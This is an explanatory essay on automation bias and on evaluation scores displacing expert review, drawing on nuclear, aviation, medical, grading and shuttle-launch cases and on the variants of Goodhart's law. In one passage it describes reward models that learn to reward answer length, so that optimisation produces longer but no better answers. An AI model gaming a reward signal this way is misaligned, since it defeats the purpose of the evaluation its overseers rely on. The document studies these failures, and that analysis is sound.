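# Automation bias and the loss of human oversight when evaluation metrics replace human judgement

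## What are automation bias and the replacement of judgement by a metric?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and to discount, or fail to look for, evidence against it. Psychologists first described it in pilots and other people who supervise reliable machines. Organisations do something similar when they use a score to decide a question they would otherwise put to a qualified person, such as whether a power station, a diagnostic program or an AI model is safe enough to use. Both the pilot and the organisation rely on a signal that can be wrong instead of examining the system it describes.

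At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, operators misread a light on a control panel. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the Unit 2 reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve should have closed again thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Within 100 minutes the system had lost more than a third of its water, and part of the core later melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks it as the most serious accident in the operating history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of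 radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant installed the light after that incident. The light was meant to help with a stuck valve but could not detect one. This usually made no difference, because a valve that receives the signal to close nearly always closes.

A second stand-in misled the operators. No instrument measured the water level around the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The NRC explains that the operators inferred the level from a gauge on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. But boiling in the reactor pushed more water up into that tank, so the gauge rose while the core was running dry. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

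They did have evidence that something was wrong. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, which was plausible because a small leak had kept that pipe hot for weeks.

### The terms

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on some of the original experiments, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift. A commission error means acting on a wrong output although contrary evidence was available. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an electronic checklist names it, although the other instruments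 indicate that a different engine is on fire. If a panel indicator counts as an automated output, the crew at Three Mile Island made both kinds of error. They left a backup valve open because nothing on the panel suggested they needed to close it, and they throttled the cooling pumps because a gauge was rising.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that automation bias requires contrary evidence. On their account, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that nothing in the cockpit contradicts has made an error but has not shown automation bias. They also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the evidence available to them, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The hot pipe case doesn't fit neatly into either form, since the supervisor knew the reading but explained it away.

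Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because people expect it to work. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote in an email that while trying out the company's Autopilot he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls. Such inattention counts as complacency whether or not the system malfunctions. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form of automation bias closely resembles complacency.

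The other terms concern measurement, and one invented case will serve for all of them. A hospital is deciding whether to buy a program that marks possible tumours on X-ray images. Nobody can observe the program's safety directly, so the hospital needs a metric, a number that serves as a proxy for such a quality. It picks the share of known tumours that the program marks. The evaluation is the repeatable test procedure that yields the number: staff run the program on 1,000 archived images, of which 100 contain a confirmed tumour. If it marks 90 of them, its detection rate is 90 per cent. (A detection rate is the share of real faults that a test or a reviewer catches; statisticians call it sensitivity.)

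In expert review, a qualified person examines the system or case directly and may look for anything, including what the score doesn't cover. A radiologist who spends a week with the program might find that it fails on images from a make of scanner missing from the archive. Human oversight is people's ability to notice that a system is failing and to change or stop what it does. The hospital has this oversight if the radiologist can spot the scanner problem and get the program switched off.

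### The operator and the organisation

A radiologist makes an operator's mistake by accepting the program's all-clear on one patient despite a visible shadow on the image. A hospital board makes a different mistake if it buys the program because of its 90 per cent score and cancels the radiologist's week of trials to save time. The board never looks at an image. It makes a single decision, and any fault that the archive did not contain will then affect every patient in the department.

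Operator training at Three Mile Island had a version of this problem too. The plant's candidates for an operator's licence scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations, and the training programme met the NRC's standard. The utility tended to treat a pass as proof of good training, yet a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark. The simulator on which crews practised could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, the combination the operators faced on the morning of the accident. Their good marks had little bearing on whether they could handle it.

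Existing research comes close to addressing automation bias at this organisational level. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. To illustrate the organisation's role, it compares two American air-defence systems with much the same automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics faulted its training for favouring rote drills over judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misclassified two coalition aircraft and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode and a human operator had confirmed the engagement. The Navy, by contrast, had several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, and its manuals warned them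 that the equipment might be faulty.

In the Patriot case, the organisation sets the conditions, but the operator is still the one who over-trusts the system. The British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues also class as automation bias, is closer to a case of the institution itself following an output. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People in charge accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were stealing.

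The two levels combine when a reviewer sees the score before the case. A good score then affects the reviewer much as a silent alarm affects a pilot, and someone who expects to find nothing is likely to search less. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of serious faults, and a reviewer who does not know the result catches 70 per cent of the faults the test misses. Together they miss 30 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, or 6 per cent of all serious faults. If seeing the passing score first reduces the reviewer's catch rate to 20 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, which is not much better than the 20 per cent the test misses alone.

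The loss is worse for faults that the test cannot detect, because the reviewer was the only check on them. The share of these faults missed rises from 30 to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and experiments are needed to measure how much a score reduces a reviewer's vigilance. But the arithmetic explains how an organisation can pay for two checks and get little more than one. Managers may then treat a reviewer's report that lists no faults as independent confirmation of the score, even though the score has influenced the review.

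### Where the ideas come from

The work on automation goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), who observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person to do every task the designers could not automate, watch the machine and step in when it fails. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" for using automated cues in place of a vigilant search for information. A year later, Parasuraman and Riley placed it in a wider scheme of use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have done better than people do.

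The term has kept nearly the same meaning in discussions of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as overreliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act also uses the term, and requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of the bias.

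Research on measures developed separately. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social programmes in the same decade, arguing that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. Both were describing measures that somebody gains by manipulating. A metric can also mislead people who are honest about it if they forget what it measures, as happened with the light at Three Mile Island, from which nobody gained anything.

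### What it means to call an organisation biased

Mosier and Skitka coined "automation bias" to describe individuals. Extending it to a company or a regulator assumes that the organisation followed a score despite contrary evidence that existed or that ordinary effort would have produced. Ordinary effort matters because an organisation chooses what evidence to collect, whereas a pilot has to work with the instruments in the cockpit. If only existing evidence counted, a hospital could clear itself of bias by never having a radiologist check the program. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor's manufacturer already had the evidence. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, and it had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers had warned that operators needed more precise instructions.

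An organisation may rely on a score because of cost, deadlines or a rule that mentions only the score, so extending automation bias to organisations does not assume that they have minds or take mental shortcuts as a tired pilot does. Error rates from experiments on individuals therefore do not carry over to boards and regulators, and the claim about organisations needs separate evidence. The score also does not have to come from a machine, since people marked the licensing examinations.

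It may even be that no individual in the organization is biased. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds on some of the targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. If the analysts had no time to verify anything, they argue, the wrongful killings resulted from misuse of the system and not from automation bias. On the extended use of the term, the question is then whether whoever decided that a few seconds was enough was biased.

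The word "bias" here does not imply that the measurement was wrong and the human right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a Navy ship with the AEGIS system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under great stress during a fight with Iranian ships, reported it as military and descending.

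## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question in simulators, where they can schedule a machine's failures and count how many people notice. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people become worse at catching automation's failures when its reliability is constant. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. Some participants had a routine that caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while others had one whose reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the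 people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than those with variable reliability.

The complacency appeared only when people had something else to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The constant condition also included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability matters as well as quality.

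Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, then compared 40 undergraduates who had an automated aid with 40 who had none. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, the students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The trials included 100 events that required attention. The aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

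Aviation Today (2000) gives the figures that the team published in 1999. People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not report, while people without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. People with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The participants were students earning course credit, though later writers sometimes describe them as flight crews, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does.

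The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. On the 88 events where it worked, the aided group got 11 more right than the unaided group. On the 12 where it failed, the unaided group got nearly all of them right and the aided group fewer than six. The aid is worth having if all mistakes are equally serious. If mistakes on those 12 events are twice as serious as the others, the aided group does worse overall.

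Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues, which used a simulator with modern electronic displays. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

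Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. A reviewer can likewise honestly report a confirmation that never took place, which makes reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they checked less reliable. No group faced the false fire without the alerting system, so that result alone doesn't show how much of the error came from automation. But Aviation Today also reports a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with a paper one.

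### Attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review of this research that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. People with several tasks look where looking is most useful. A joystick needs correcting every second, whereas a glance at a reliable monitor nearly always confirms that all is well, so they check the monitor less often. They then discover fewer failures, which makes the machine seem more reliable than it is. The habit lasts until a failure is too conspicuous to miss. This fits the 1993 results, because people with no competing task could check the automation without neglecting anything else, and people whose automation periodically got worse kept encountering its failures.

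People also sometimes complete every step of a check, with the contrary evidence in front of them, and still follow the machine because they didn't pay enough attention to that evidence. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence that they took in the information on it.

Experience with a reliable machine helps less than one might expect because most checks find nothing wrong. Even pilots who fly often get very little practice at catching a false fire warning. Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Digital Health Insights reports that doctors in one experiment appeared no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors.

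Skitka tested whether a second person helps catch faults by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Each co-pilot also had multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment did not test a colleague whose only job was to watch. Still, the result fits older findings on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they made alone. Skitka has suggested that people loaf in the same way when their teammate is a computer.

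Warnings mostly work by changing beliefs, and the students' beliefs were not the main problem. The aid correctly notified them of 94 per cent of events, but they estimated the figure at about 81 per cent. They also knew that the gauges, which were on the same screen, were always right. In the experiment with pairs, neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor training people that they must verify had any effect on errors. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors.

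Some warnings do work, however. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, published in 2026, found that people warned about possible AI errors were less likely to absorb the system's bias. The effect on noticing errors was modest, as 93 per cent of the people who were warned reported noticing errors, compared with 82 per cent of the rest.

### When checking stops paying

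Checking a system less often can be a reasonable decision as well as a lapse. Checking takes time, and it is worthwhile only when *p* × *L* × *c* > *k*, where *p* is the probability of an error, *L* is the loss the error would cause, *c* is the chance that the check catches it, and *k* is the value of the time the check takes.

Suppose a program fills in payment forms and a clerk can review each one before it goes out. A wrong payment costs £500. A review costs £5 of the clerk's time and catches 80 per cent of errors. When the program is right 90 per cent of the time, a review saves an average of £40 (0.1 × £500 × 0.8), well above its cost. When the program is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the same review saves an average of 40 pence. A review saves more than it costs only when the error rate is above 1.25 per cent.

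| Program's reliability | Average saving from one review | Does the clerk review? | Wrong payments per 1,000 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £40 | Yes | 20 |
| 98.7% | £5.20 | Yes | 2.6 |
| 98.8% | £4.80 | No | 12 |
| 99.9% | £0.40 | No | 1 |

When the program is 99.9 per cent reliable, the office makes far fewer wrong payments than it did at 90 per cent, even though nobody is checking. But when reliability rises from 98.7 to 98.8 per cent, the clerk stops reviewing and wrong payments increase more than fourfold. The clerk is right to stop, because the time saved is worth slightly more than the extra losses. A manager who knew only that the program had improved, however, would expect fewer wrong payments.

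Real reviewers can also check a little less instead of stopping altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the time people spend checking AI output, in which they spend less time checking when they believe the error rate is lower. It predicts that if workers judge the error rate correctly, better AI will not reduce the number of errors that get through until the workers stop checking altogether.

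Suppose that in the payment office each minute of checking costs £1 and catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, so that five minutes catch 80 per cent. The clerk should stop when another minute would save less than £1, which happens when about 6 forms in 1,000 are still wrong, whatever the initial error rate. Reaching that point takes a little under nine minutes a form if the program errs on 10 per cent of forms, and under four if it errs on 2 per cent. The better program therefore saves five minutes a form but does not reduce the number of wrong payments. *Counting the Bandages* adds that under other assumptions the number of remaining errors is only approximately constant, and better models then let slightly more errors through.

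Both calculations assume that a check works equally well however rare the errors are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, points out that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If so, *c* falls along with *p*, and the case for checking weakens faster than it would if only *p* fell. The paper also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate.

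*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives AI advice before deciding how much to investigate independently. The advice can reduce the person's own investigation so much that the final decision is worse than it would have been without it. The effort saved may still leave that person better off, but not the other people affected by the decision.

People who supervise AI agents describe something close to this calculation. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), they said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and that further checks seemed less valuable after a run of successes. One deliberately engaged less when a task didn't warrant more effort. Others realised only later that they had been checking less, one of them after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The calculation and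 the attention account probably both apply, with people first choosing to check less and then doing so out of habit, without reconsidering the choice.

### How sensible reviewers leave an organisation unprotected

A clerk may have little reason to do a review that the firm should want, because the £500 might be only the part of the loss that falls on the clerk's department. If a wrong payment costs the whole firm £10,000 and the system is 99.9 per cent reliable, a review is worth £8 to the firm but only 40 pence to the department.

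Adding a second reviewer can also lead to nobody checking the form. At 95 per cent reliability, the first review of a form saves £20. If the first clerk does it properly, only 1 per cent of forms are still wrong when they reach the second clerk, whose review then saves £4, less than the £5 it costs. The second clerk can therefore reasonably rely on the first. But the first can reason the same way about the second, and if both do, they both sign the form without reviewing it.

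The most serious gap in the calculation is the error rate, *p*, which, as *Counting the Bandages* observes, people can only estimate from work that somebody has audited. Suppose the office handles 1,000 forms a day at 99.9 per cent reliability and every clerk has stopped reviewing. Then a software update raises the error rate to 5 per cent. Reviewing would now be worthwhile for everyone, at £20 a form, but nobody knows it, and 50 wrong payments go out each day until outsiders complain. Reviewing 20 random forms a day would cost £100 and would catch at least one error on more than half of the days after the update. No single clerk has a reason to pay for that, because the benefit of finding out that the program has changed goes to everyone who uses it.

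An organisation could hire conscientious people who trust the machine only as much as its accuracy warrants and still end up with no working check, because each person decides about one form at a time.

### What automation leaves to people

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can still recognise an error. Bainbridge (1983) questioned this in *Ironies of Automation*, before most of the experiments took place. The paper is about operators of industrial processes. Designers leave them tasks that include handling abnormal situations nobody foresaw. These are the hardest parts of the job, and operators now face them without the routine work that used to give them practice.

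Manual skill fades when people don't use it. So does the knowledge needed to diagnose an unusual fault, which people build up by acting on a process and seeing what happens. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand also has a current picture of its state, whereas one who is called in during an emergency has to construct that picture while the situation gets worse. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were living off the skills of operators who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. (Later research on pilots' manual flying and on doctors who use AI during colonoscopies has tested this concern.)

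Bainbridge also argued that if a designer installs a computer to make decisions because it takes more into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person supervising it cannot check in real time that it is right. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Operators whose systems hardly ever fail would then need the most training.

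People who lose practice at checking are less likely to catch errors, which makes checking less worthwhile, so they practise even less. This argument comes from how work is organised rather than from experiments, and it is stronger for skills that decay quickly.

### Experiments with AI

Recent experiments have moved from flight simulators to office and classroom work. The largest test of professionals covered here is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers needed only simple arithmetic to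 work out the fair mark.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away, which is about 14 per cent further. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, which gives the 22 per cent increase that the researchers report. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference.

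The teachers did poorly with either label. When the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, they still left nearly half of the three-point error uncorrected, even though the answer was more or less on the page. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from deferring to an existing mark, and the AI label adds a smaller amount. The teachers had also never seen this AI grade anything, so they can't have learned from its record that checking was pointless. This makes the experiment evidence about the reputation of AI more than about the effect of long reliability.

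Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. They asked about the grader's competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI below the human colleague in both versions. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, one of the most striking findings is that younger, more highly qualified and technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI. The effect was clear within those groups and not in their counterparts, but Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain.

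Another experiment varied how much effort it took to make a correction. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that had been pulled from tables in company reports, some of them wrongly. Experts had already established the right values. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for this result. People who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier also corrected fewer. The first result is what we would expect if people check less when checking takes more effort, and it held even for errors that participants could find in the table.

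Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has grown since their previous report, in January 2025. They add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Long-term evidence is scarce. Most experiments last an hour or less, but the worry is that people will check a reliable system less after months of use.

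### Where the bias is small or absent

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in and knew nothing about. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

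Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits the calculation. A person paid by the task loses money by checking and loses nothing when the answer is wrong. Many of the classic results also come from people who lost nothing when they were wrong, including students who took part in a simulated flight for course credit, so it would be a mistake to treat 41 or 65 per cent as the error rate of people at work.

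Expertise and a realistic task do not remove the problem, though, as the pilots with the false engine fire showed. People can also make the opposite error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

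## How does a score replace expert review, and what does it then miss?

An organisation can replace expert review with a score without ever deciding to. At the hospital that was choosing a program to mark tumours on X-ray images, the radiologist who tries out each program at first treats its detection rate as background information. After comparing several programs, the board sets a minimum rate of 85 per cent so that the radiologist doesn't spend a week testing a poor one. The radiologist is satisfied with the next three programs that reach the minimum, so the board starts to treat reaching it as approval and cuts the trial week as duplicated work. If the radiologist later objects to a program, the board asks how many tumours it will miss, and nobody can answer without the trial. The radiologist can say only that something looks wrong, as some expert testers did before OpenAI launched an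 update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

Each of these steps saves time and has a sensible reason. But the sequence is hypothetical, and the evidence for the individual steps comes from settings as different as accounting experiments and accident inquiries.

### Why the number gains ground

Part of the explanation is surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the thing it represents. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2011) named it in *Lost in Translation* and tested it in two experiments. Surrogation was strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and weaker when it depended on several. They based their prediction on the idea that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A reviewer, for example, may check whether a program scored above 85 per cent instead of judging whether it is safe.

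Pay makes surrogation worse but is not necessary for it. *Surrogation*, a later paper on measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it, and its evidence supports the view that keeping the measure and the goal separate takes more effort than merging them. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who had helped to select a strategy surrogated less. If the same holds for safety thresholds, the board members who set the 85 per cent minimum are less likely to surrogate than their successors, who took no part in the discussion that produced it.

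These experiments concern individual managers and don't explain why experts give way. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that strict quantification owes much to political and administrative pressure. Officials suspected of bias by the public can point to a rule, which makes their decisions at least look impersonal. Porter describes quantitative objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". A review of the book, *book review trust in numbers* (2024), describes a conflict that the radiologist would recognise. Professionals ask the public to trust their private knowledge, and when the public refuses, they have to produce something that outsiders can understand. The review also cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's point that this demand distorts experts' decisions as well as their explanations, because they start to favour whatever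 they can justify to non-experts.

The public may have good reason to distrust experts, and replacing a careless or corrupt one with a number can be an improvement. Porter doubts that people are generally better off when numbers replace experts, but that is a judgement about many different cases.

The accounting professor Michael Power described a related change in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its system for controlling the work, and organisations learn to produce the records these audits need. An auditor at the hospital would confirm that staff had run the test and that the program had passed, but would not look at an image either. Porter and Power both rely on the history and observation of institutions, which can show how a number gains authority but not how often it displaces a better judgement.

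### The Challenger teleconference

In a well-known case, experts had to justify their disagreement in numbers before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people at three sites discussed by telephone whether to launch the next morning, when the forecast temperature was about 26°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of each booster. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and they feared the rings would move into place too slowly to hold back the hot gas. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight.

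Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident what happened on the call. When people asked him to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't. He had inspected the seals from the coldest flight and seen how much soot had leaked past the first ring, but he had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. Someone objected that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour, during which a senior executive told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

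Lund told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Before that evening, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. The change mattered because nobody had flight data for 26°F, and when evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. Under the usual rule, the lack of data would have stopped the launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that even with hindsight the engineers could not have proved that the cold would make the seals fail, because five of them did not fail.

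The managers did have a number from tests in which Thiokol cut pieces out of O-rings and found that a ring still sealed with a cut of 125 thousandths of an inch. The tests measured how much damage a ring could tolerate, but the engineers were mainly worried about how quickly a cold ring would move.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from the original records that the managers had followed NASA's rules and that the rules were the problem, a view she summarises in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997). Many people had concluded from the Commission's report that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden their engineers and broken safety rules. NASA's engineering culture allowed hunches in the laboratory but required quantitative data behind any launch recommendation. Thiokol's charts did not meet that standard. They set a limit of 53°F but included data suggesting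 that the rings would hold at 30°F, and some of the charts had previously supported recommendations to fly. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. Vaughan also notes that managers who believed the launch was unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

NASA managers gave a similar explanation at the time, saying they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had an obvious interest in saying so. Vaughan relies on more than their word, but the claim that they followed every rule is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the rules. A NASA project manager had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of the O-rings, six times in a row, and the Commission found that the most senior officials knew about neither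 the restriction nor the waivers.

The two readings disagree about blame but are compatible on the burden of proof. Engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the eve of one. A demand for numbers protects the crew when somebody wants to fly, because weak evidence then stops the launch, but it works against them when somebody wants to stop. Vaughan concludes that a decision to launch needed quantitative evidence, but that concern and hunches should have been enough for a decision not to. If so, an organisation can reverse the burden of proof unintentionally by applying its normal standard of evidence to a warning.

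In 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, which only the images could have established. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this directly with the Challenger call. According to the report, engineers also said that a computer analysis of the foam strike was incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it took it to be rigorous and left out the uncertainties when briefing more senior managers. The Board's explanation closely follows Vaughan's, but it is not independent support. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how the theory passed from sociology into policy after the accident.

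Neither flight was approved on the basis of a single score, so the two accidents are evidence about what happens to an objection that isn't backed by numbers, and only indirect evidence about thresholds.

### Four ways a good measure goes bad

A threshold also changes which systems the experts see, because it selects for those that score well. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model this with a regulator who cannot observe the real goal and so permits only what scores above a cutoff. The more strongly the regulator selects on the score, the less informative the score may be about the goal. The paper distinguishes four ways this happens.

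Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height goes with ability, but the method also picks tall people who can't play. In the simplest model a score is the true quality plus random error, and if both follow a bell curve, then

expected lead in quality = lead in score × (variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)).

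If quality and the error in its measurement vary equally, a program that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Both are right, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can adjust for the noise, but the adjustment won't show which of the high scorers were lucky.

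In extremal Goodhart, selecting for extreme scores leads to conditions where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may work well up to its design speed but read too low above it. People who have learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone raises the measure in a way that leaves the goal unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a program that grades answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

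Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further is useless, and strong when it harms the real goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If large discrepancies are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from them rather than from quality, and pushing the score higher can harm the goal.

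### Faults that the test cannot register

A test can also miss faults when nobody is optimising for its score. Suppose a system has 20 faults, 16 of a kind the test measures and 4 of kinds it does not. The test catches 90 per cent of the measured kind, or 14.4 on average. The dashboard shows 90 per cent because the people who built the test could only check it against kinds of fault they had thought of. But the test catches only 72 per cent of all the faults. It misses 5.6 on average, including all 4 that it does not measure.

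The dashboard is the same whether a reviewer works independently and catches 60 per cent of those 5.6, leaving 2.24, or defers to the score and catches only 20 per cent, leaving 4.48.

Now suppose that engineers improve the test.

| Detection rate on the dashboard | True detection rate | Faults that escape the test | Share of these that are unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 7.2 | 56% |
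| 90% | 72% | 5.6 | 71% |
| 95% | 76% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 4.16 | 96% |
| 100% | 80% | 4 | 100% |

The improvements are real, but the test can never detect more than 80 per cent of all faults, and a growing share of those that remain are ones it cannot register. Similarly, a refinery that judges its safety by injury rates can miss the risk of an explosion. Protection against the remaining faults therefore depends more on review just when the score makes review look least necessary. If the rise in the score from 90 to 100 per cent persuades the independent reviewer to defer, the number of faults left at the end rises from 2.24 to 3.2, even though the test has improved.

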